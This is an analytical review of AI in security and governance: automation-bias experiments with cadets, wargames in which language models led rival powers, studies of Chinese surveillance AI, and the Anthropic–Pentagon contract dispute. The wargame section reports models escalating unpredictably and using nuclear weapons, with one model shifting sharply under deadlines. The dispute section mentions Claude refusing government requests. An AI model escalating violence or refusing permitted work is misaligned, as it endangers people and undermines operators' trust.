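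Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

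Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the largest experiment on the subject, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an answer, which was as likely to be wrong as right, and participants could change theirs. The researchers told some participants that the adviser had been tested extensively and others that testing was still under way.

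People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those who knew a little followed it too readily. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. But the experiment gives little evidence about real experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered its AI quiz questions correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier tasks, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18% for the public group. The paper's headline rates, 3.9% and 9%, are lower because they also include tasks on which the advice was right. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed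 the adviser had been extensively tested, but that information made almost no difference to the public group.

These results are encouraging, but they can't show that military training caused the difference. The public data was three years older, from before chatbots became common, and came from nine countries, while the cadets attended an American academy. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice rounds, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. But the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

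The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier tasks. This probably overstates their distrust. The researchers counted a rejection whenever participants did not switch to the AI's correct answer, and the totals suggest that this included participants who had already chosen that answer. Among the cadets, there were 229 supposed rejections in roughly 260 tasks with correct advice. Cadets usually identified the aircraft correctly by themselves, so most of them probably had no reason to switch.

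The experiment could not measure the mistakes people make when a machine fails to alert them to a problem. Officials described this kind of mistake at Minab, where some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence. The experiment also could not show how people behave after months of good advice from a machine. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Users of a targeting system that is nearly always right might therefore be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

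Kahn and colleagues also tested cadets rather than serving officers. They describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and want others to repeat it with sergeants and mid-career officers.

Even well-trained officers may have little chance to correct a machine if their commanders have told them to accept its output. Kahn and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with Lavender in Gaza. Citing a Washington Post report, they argue that early accounts of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the system was used as it was because of the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, better training for the officers would have changed little.

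### Language models in simulated crises

Language models can also advise officials in a crisis. In 2023 the Pentagon was testing five of them as military planners in a simulated conflict, according to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). Rivera and colleagues worried that officials overloaded with information might carry out a model's proposals with little deliberation.

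Rivera and colleagues tested five models, each in a game where copies of it played the leaders of eight invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had more than 200 national security experts work in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same teams. The models made many of the same broad choices as the experts but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their decisions. These studies used models that companies have long since replaced.

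Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). In each of the 21 games, two models led rival nuclear powers through a crisis, such as a dispute over an alliance or a threat to a regime's survival. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced what they intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes an accident made a nuclear action more severe than the model had chosen, and only that model was told it was an accident.

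At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved a concession or surrender.

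GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. This is probably the most useful result for safety testing, because a model that seems cautious in one scenario may behave very differently in another. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other features of those scenarios.

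The high rate of nuclear use is harder to interpret, because the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action in a turn gained territory in proportion to how much more severe it was, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A country could also win by launching an all-out nuclear war, unless its rival did the same in that turn. In one game Claude described itself as "close to total victory" because of its territorial lead, so the models seem to have understood how to win.

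The briefings also encouraged escalation. They described one leader as having a high tolerance for risk, and one scenario told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the same briefings led to very different games. For example, when GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance crisis, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how often any of them would use nuclear weapons in a game where doing so would destroy its own country.

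A more general objection to all these studies is that a model's play in a game does not predict what a commander would do. A president may be afraid of dying, has advisers who can object and gives orders that other people must carry out, none of which applied to the models. Payne agrees that the games are artificial and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. In defence of the method, he notes that Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, two leading theorists of nuclear strategy, also worked without data from real nuclear crises. He argues that researchers can learn from the models once they know where the models do and do not reason like people.

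That is a reasonable defence of simulation as a source of ideas, but 21 games cannot establish the odds of war. Payne also notes that armed forces already use AI to support decisions, so a model could influence a commander without having any authority. Rivera and colleagues raise a similar worry about reliance on advice. But no person received advice in either set of games, so neither tested whether anyone would follow it. The West Point experiment did test this, but only with advice about the identity of an aircraft. To find out whether language models make escalation more likely, researchers could have serving officers play the same crisis with and without a model's advice, under rules that sometimes reward a concession.

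## Statistical studies of surveillance AI and political control

To find out whether governments that buy surveillance AI face less protest, researchers have to compare many places over several years. An experiment can test whether a cadet trusts a machine, but it can't answer this question. The comparison also has to account for police buying more cameras when they expect trouble. Most attempts to do this are by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They study facial recognition, mainly in China, where the finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts.

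### Unrest, weather and police purchases

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them to 7,837 companies that make facial recognition. About 28,000 of the matched contracts came from police and other public security agencies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers measured unrest using GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. Only about a quarter of the events they counted were protests. The others were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott.

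When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A new factory, for example, might bring labour disputes and also more tax money for the police. The researchers dealt with this by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside officials' control. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm might keep people at home in one city while another has clear skies and a protest. If police in the second city then buy more facial recognition, the unrest probably caused the purchase, because it was largely chance that the unrest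 happened there and not in the first city.

The actual calculation used 18 daily weather measures and a statistical procedure that selects the combinations that best predict unrest. Weather was a useful predictor only when combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. This method raised the estimated effect to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. But the procedure divides the data at random, and when the researchers repeated it with 100 different random starting points, the median estimate was 0.24. The published figure is therefore somewhat high, though the median is still close to the estimate from the simple comparison.

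The method works only if weather affects police purchases solely through unrest. A storm that ruined a harvest, for instance, could also affect purchases by reducing local tax revenue. The estimates barely changed when the researchers adjusted for local income and government revenue, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Whether the purchases reduce unrest

Because unrest leads to purchases, the researchers could not simply compare prefectures that owned a lot of facial recognition with those that owned little. They asked instead whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police already owned more of it. In simplified form, their model is:

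unrest = a × weather + b × AI + c × (weather × AI)

Here "weather" is the amount of unrest expected from the weather, and "AI" is the facial recognition that the police had bought by the previous quarter. The full model also adjusts for lasting differences between prefectures and for changes that affected all of them. If c is negative, facial recognition weakens the link between weather and unrest.

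With all the adjustments, a was 0.95 and c was −0.27, measured in standard deviations. Weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest than average therefore raised unrest by 0.95 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock of facial recognition. The same weather raised unrest by 0.68 standard deviations, just over a quarter less, in a prefecture whose stock was one standard deviation larger. The reduction was more than half where police had built up both facial recognition and cameras, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

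These results are less certain than those on purchases. The margin of error around the reduction runs from about 2% to 54%. A few places also had far more unrest than others, so they may have heavily influenced the result.

The main threat to this finding is that police forces' stock of facial recognition, unlike the weather, was not a matter of luck. Police who bought a lot of it may also have recruited more informers or put more pressure on local organisers. To check, the researchers looked at facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. It had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that the effect came from police use. But the gap between the police and non-police estimates is uncertain. If the two estimates are independent, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in eleven even if the true effects were the same.

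Unrest might also have seemed to fall because the news reported less of it. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that they found similar results for events that differed in political sensitivity. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Their data on police staffing are relevant to the fear that software lets a government carry out repression with fewer people. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

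### More arrests and less welfare

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) examined how local governments change their behaviour when they can watch people more closely. Xu's theory starts from the fact that people in a dictatorship hide their opposition. A government that cannot tell its committed opponents from people with milder complaints may spend money on welfare and public services for everybody, so that the latter have less reason to join a protest. If surveillance reveals the committed opponents, the government can arrest them and has less need to please everyone else.

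Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China built in stages. The first stage connected population databases to identity scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey.

Some counties had this system by 2005 and others got it later. Xu compared the change in security spending between the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences, and found that spending rose 11.6% more in the counties that had the system by 2005. Two other methods, which account differently for the possibility that spending in these counties was already following a different trend, gave estimates of 3.6% and 6.9%.

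The second stage added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties and districts received in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared them with other counties using a database of political prisoners drawn from human rights groups' lists. On average, each pilot county detained about 0.1 more people a year, a large increase compared with the average of 0.13 for all counties. When Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang and used a more cautious method, the estimate fell to 0.04. By 2017 the two groups were again detaining similar numbers of people. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents by then, or that people had learned to hide.

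In counties that finished the first stage early, annual security spending rose by about 29 million yuan more than elsewhere, and welfare spending rose by about 31 million yuan less. Education spending did not clearly change. Places that piloted the cameras had 2.4% fewer hospital beds and produced 4.7% less grain than Xu would have expected without the pilots, but there was no detectable change in the number of welfare centres or school pupils. Grain output is a poor measure of a government's generosity, since it also falls when a city builds on its farmland.

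The main weakness is that Xu identified counties as early finishers if they were in one of about 40 prefectures whose police had won a ministry award for completing the system well. Police who win such awards may be more motivated or better connected than others, and might have spent more anyway. Spending in the two groups followed similar paths before 2006, which eases this concern, but Xu had only two years of spending data after that. Much of the technology also predates modern facial recognition, so the study is better evidence about digital surveillance in general than about AI.

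Surveillance could also increase dissent. Nandong argues in *State surveillance and collective dissent* that surveillance can create a climate of fear, because people expect a well-informed government to repress more, but that it can also help citizens coordinate when they have access to public information. The argument is theoretical, but the Chinese estimates are averages and could hide places where surveillance provoked dissent.

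### What suppliers gain from police contracts

The second half of *AI-tocracy* examines the companies. Chinese firms have to register new software with the industry ministry, so the researchers could count how many products each firm released before and after its first police contract. They treated a contract as politically motivated if it came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter.

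Companies that won such a contract released about ten more products over the next two years, an increase of about 49%. Roughly half of these were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast beforehand.

Any government contract might help a company, so the researchers also compared these firms with others whose first contract came from a non-police public body in a place with similar unrest. The firms with police contracts still released about ten more products. When the researchers adjusted for the size of the company and its contract, the advantage fell to about four products and was no longer statistically significant. When they used weather to identify the places with unrest, the advantage remained significant after the same adjustment. Money therefore probably explains part of the benefit, but perhaps not all.

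Data may explain some of the rest. A facial recognition model learns from examples, and the police have many. A company that improves its model on police video can use what it has learned in a system for shops or offices, and can reuse the video for later products.

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) measured how much surveillance video each police agency could collect, then compared how companies' output changed after contracts with data-rich and data-poor agencies. Companies with data-rich contracts developed "significantly and substantially more" commercial AI software. Comparing changes controls for lasting differences between companies, but it does not fully rule out that agencies with many cameras chose companies that were about to grow. In an article for VoxChina, the researchers argued that China's interest in surveillance fits well with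 promoting AI innovation, but may harm privacy.

Both papers measure innovation by counting new software products, some of which may be only small advances. *AI-tocracy* uses a model to sort products by intended customer. The model's median accuracy was only 72%, so the division between government and commercial software is approximate.

They also looked at exports, as a sign that the products could compete abroad. Companies with politically motivated police contracts were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than those with other government contracts. This result probably depends on a few large groups, because only 1% of the companies with such contracts ever exported and the calculation gave more weight to companies with many subsidiaries.

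The researchers found no sign that facial recognition companies without contracts released less software. If the contracts had drawn staff and investment away from these companies, the industry as a whole might not have gained. The researchers did not study other kinds of AI, which may have lost talent to facial recognition.

### Who buys surveillance AI from abroad

The broadest survey of adoption is *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a 2019 report by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Its bibliography covers 75 countries. One full-time researcher and some volunteers compiled its index, which Feldstein calls a snapshot.

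In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) started with that bibliography and searched company websites and news reports for more sales. They found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215. The researchers then used Polity, a standard rating of political systems, to separate importing countries that were mature democracies from weak democracies and autocracies.

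| Average deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals, so autocracies are not the main buyers of surveillance AI. Because richer countries tend to buy more of every advanced technology, the researchers compared these purchases with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and drones. By that comparison, autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI, especially from China. American exports did not skew toward autocracies and weak democracies in this way.

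Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases had not been rising before the unrest, and their imports of other advanced Chinese technology did not rise during it. The researchers take this as evidence that unrest caused the purchases, as it seems to have done inside China.

The case that the purchases then damaged the importers' institutions is less convincing. Those institutions weakened around the same time, but they might have weakened just as much without the cameras. A government that has decided to crack down may buy cameras, arrest journalists and rig an election as parts of one plan.

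The data are also limited because they come largely from company announcements, and American firms may not disclose sales to autocracies, though the results were similar when the researchers excluded American exports. Each deal counts once, regardless of its size. The database includes a Huawei project for safer cities in Laos and a German security system for a bridge near Hong Kong, but a count of deals does not show how the buyers used the technology.

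### Whether the loop works in a democracy

Together, the studies describe a loop. Unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, which seems to make later unrest less likely. The contracts give companies money and data, which help them make better products that the police and foreign governments can buy. Beraja and colleagues note that the loop can fail, because a ruler strong enough to seize a successful company may discourage people from building one.

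The findings about companies carry over to democracies most easily. American military research funding helped to create the internet, Israel's army supports its technology sector, and Palantir built a large commercial business after starting with government work. But China's suppliers seem to benefit from access to police data, whereas Palantir's customers generally keep control of their own records. Where contracts and privacy law prevent a supplier from training commercial products on police files, a government contract brings money and experience, but probably less of an advantage in data.

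It is harder to tell whether unrest has the same effect on purchases. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, but that comparison leaves out domestic suppliers. If an American police department responded to a protest by buying American software, the purchase would not appear in international trade data.

None of these studies measured whether police AI reduces protest in a democracy. American cities would suit such a study because their police have adopted these tools at different times. Researchers could test whether a sunny weekend brings out fewer protesters after a city's police start using facial recognition than before.

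Courts can interrupt the loop. The judge in Oregon restricted arrests after agents had used ELITE, but London's police won their case. Competition between suppliers has a narrower effect. When North Rhine-Westphalia replaces Palantir with Celonis, it will depend less on one American company, but its police will still be able to search people's combined records. Elections can remove the officials who bought a system, but their successors usually keep the software and the records.

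The trade study groups weak democracies with autocracies, so it cannot show how weak democracies behave on their own. But weak democracies also hold elections, so the pattern gives some reason to doubt that elections are enough without strong institutions. Mature democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI showed no decline in the quality of their elections. This is somewhat reassuring, although people could become afraid to protest even in a country that still counts its votes honestly.

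## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also check a government's power by refusing to sell its software or by selling it only for certain uses. Anthropic tried to limit how its Claude models could be used, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from public business. The two lawsuits that followed revealed emails and memos that would normally have stayed secret.

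In July 2025 the Pentagon signed two-year agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it blacked out. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and the Pentagon expected them to help shape how the armed forces used the results. These prototypes became the basis of the AI tools that now run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

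### What Anthropic's limits consisted of

A company can restrict a model by training it to refuse certain requests, by running separate software that detects misuse and intervenes, or by writing limits into the contract. The limits in this dispute were only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers. The monitoring software on Claude Gov recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not see them and the software could not block anything.

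The limits therefore depended on the customer keeping its word. Microsoft was in a similar position with Israel's defence ministry, and learned from journalists what its customer was doing.

By January 2026 Anthropic's policy allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without a person deciding on the target. After vetting the company for 18 months, the Pentagon gave it a top secret clearance while these limits were in place.

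### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

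The difference matters when a use is legal but the supplier objects to it. Suppose an agency buys the location records of a million Americans from a data broker and asks a model to work out who attends which churches and protests. If government lawyers consider this lawful, a lawful-use clause permits it, but Anthropic's terms would have prohibited it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft wording for three months. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei announced that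 Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then told the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The attack on Iran began the following day. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company under two separate laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts.

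### Judge Lin's ruling against the government

District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the facts that mattered were not in dispute.

The case before Lin concerned section 3252, a 2010 law that allows the defence secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. Congress defined the danger as the risk that an adversary "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. She concluded that this meant covert attacks, not an open disagreement over contract terms.

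The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it can't reach, alter or switch off a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before deciding whether to install it. The government's lawyers dropped the claim about remote control and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many defence suppliers could try that with an update. The only difference she found was that Anthropic had asked questions and argued in public.

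Hegseth had also skipped required steps. Congress requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain why they would not work, and Lin found no sign that he had done either. Under the Pentagon's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did so while negotiating the contract. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company.

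Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that those statements were a substantial reason for the measures, and the government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without them. It argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, but nobody at the Pentagon had called the two limits a danger in the two years they had been in place. In his memo, Michael had complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

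The memo supports Lin's conclusion, but not completely, because Michael also wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because although the measures came a day after Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth had set that deadline before he refused. The breadth of the measures is harder to explain as a response to risk, because they covered agencies with no military role and business unrelated to defence.

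Lin also found that the government had violated due process, because it gave Anthropic no chance to correct the government's mistake about remote access. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

The second designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military purchasing during a war.

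On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. He said Hegseth had raised "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) gives the fullest account of the majority's reasoning, though its lawyers disagree with that reasoning. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply an altered update. It did not rely on the abandoned claim about remote control. It also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those cases.

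The majority agreed that Anthropic's statements were protected speech but found no causal connection between them and the designation, which it saw as Hegseth's reaction to the failed negotiations. It excused the lack of advance notice because the matter was urgent, with war beginning within days. It gave little weight to the government's continued work with Anthropic, which it considered limited.

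Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly a slip for "did not", because falling within the definition would have been a reason to uphold the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, and Biden appointed Lin, so the judges did not divide neatly by party.

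### How both rulings can stand

Each court ruled on a different designation, and neither has to follow the other.

| | 2010 law (section 3252) | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
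| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Subverting a system means working against its owner, but someone could manipulate software without meaning any harm. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that the 2018 Act does not require malice. It distinguished Lin's case because the two laws use different words.

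The wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation. They looked at largely the same events, but Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial cause of the government's actions, and the D.C. Circuit found that it was not. The government had appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but that court paused the appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin, the Supreme Court may have to settle the question.

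Lin lifted Trump's ban for most agencies and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, but the ruling against Anthropic matters more to contractors because the 2018 Act designation remains in force. Companies whose contracts include the Act's restrictions may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it and stop if the Pentagon tells them to, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

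On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026). That position is surprising given how many companies sell the Pentagon software they can update. No decision had been reported by early December.

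Full courts seldom agree to rehear a panel's decision. But in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. These reversals are encouraging for Anthropic, but they do not show how many similar requests the court turned down.

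### The government's case

The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law, without needing a company's permission. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Lin treated that remark as an offer to be flexible. It may have been, but a commander could reasonably find it useless. If a swarm of drones were approaching a ship, for example, software might have only seconds to choose which to shoot. If the contract forbade the software to act alone, the crew would have no time to call Anthropic.

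The government also has reason to worry about models it can't fully inspect. No one can read a model's internal numbers and list everything it might do, so testers may miss a flaw, whether accidental or deliberate. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If Anthropic added any, a military that had built its planning around Claude might have to redo it.

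The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the administration, made a similar point after Lin's decision. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

These are good reasons not to depend on Anthropic but weaker reasons to call it a security threat, because the Pentagon could have let its agreement end and bought from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The government answered that Anthropic also worked as a subcontractor, so ending the direct agreement would not have removed Claude from other companies' products. Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned this in his memo, and pointed to ordinary rules that restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. But the rule she cited exempts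 off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude, so the government's point has some merit.

Michael gave a broader explanation on CNBC on 20 November. Anthropic's terms, he said, ruled out weapons development and battlefield management software, and he asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions go well beyond the two in Lin's account. His explanation fits the D.C. Circuit's view that Hegseth was reacting to the company's terms and not its speech. But a supplier that openly refuses some work, as Michael described, is a different problem from one that might tamper with its product.

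### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that obeying the law is not a sufficient limit on surveillance, because legislators did not write the law with AI in mind. Amodei's example was data that companies already sell, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. A model could search all of it without a large staff. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the person using it had intended. If the law does leave this gap, which would have to be checked against the statutes, a lawful-use clause would not close it.

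Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had set its limits because of what it knew about its models' failures, not because it doubted the military's expertise. Payne's crisis games offer some support for the concern about reliability, since one model he tested behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. But this objection should weaken as models improve, and the two sides had not agreed on who would decide when a model was reliable enough. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how it trained the model, but less about the military's missions.

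Anthropic's broadest argument is that if the government can punish a refusal, other companies will be afraid to refuse. Several trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief for Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, as did 149 former judges. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that also supported Anthropic in court, called the September ruling "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked whether a logistics company could become a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

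Hegseth replied that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and that nobody had elected its executives. Refusing to sell gives a company little veto power when others will sell the same thing. Anthropic's refusal came closer to a veto in early 2026, before the Pentagon added other suppliers to its classified systems.

The limits constrained the military less than either side implied. The military could have broken them without Anthropic knowing, and the limits did not keep Claude out of combat. The Pentagon used the company's models to support operations in Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker.

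### What rivals accepted

Within days of the break, OpenAI reached an agreement to put its models on classified networks, effectively replacing Anthropic, Newsmax reported. OpenAI said the military would not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

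These limits look very similar to the ones Anthropic had refused to drop. If they restrict the Pentagon as much as Anthropic's would have, the dispute with Anthropic was probably about more than the limits, which would support Lin's view. But they may restrict it less, since legal experts question how much OpenAI's commitments mean without explicit exceptions in the contract, according to The Decoder. Amodei dismissed the agreement in a leaked memo as "80% safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

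On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection, and then added Oracle. The companies agreed to provide their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use", though some had not yet signed formal contracts. Days earlier, hundreds of Google employees had urged their chief executive to refuse classified work because the company might never learn of harmful uses.

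The terms differed. A person familiar with one agreement told Newsmax that it called for human oversight when AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously on a mission. Under Nvidia's agreement, the Pentagon will use the company's models in ways consistent with civil liberties, constitutional rights and the law, a source told the Los Angeles Times. A promise to obey the law adds little to a lawful-use clause, because the government already has to obey the law. Human oversight could be a real limit, depending on how the contract defines it.

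Michael said guardrails were "negotiable" with all the companies. This is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's January order, unless Michael meant guardrails that mostly restate what the law already requires.

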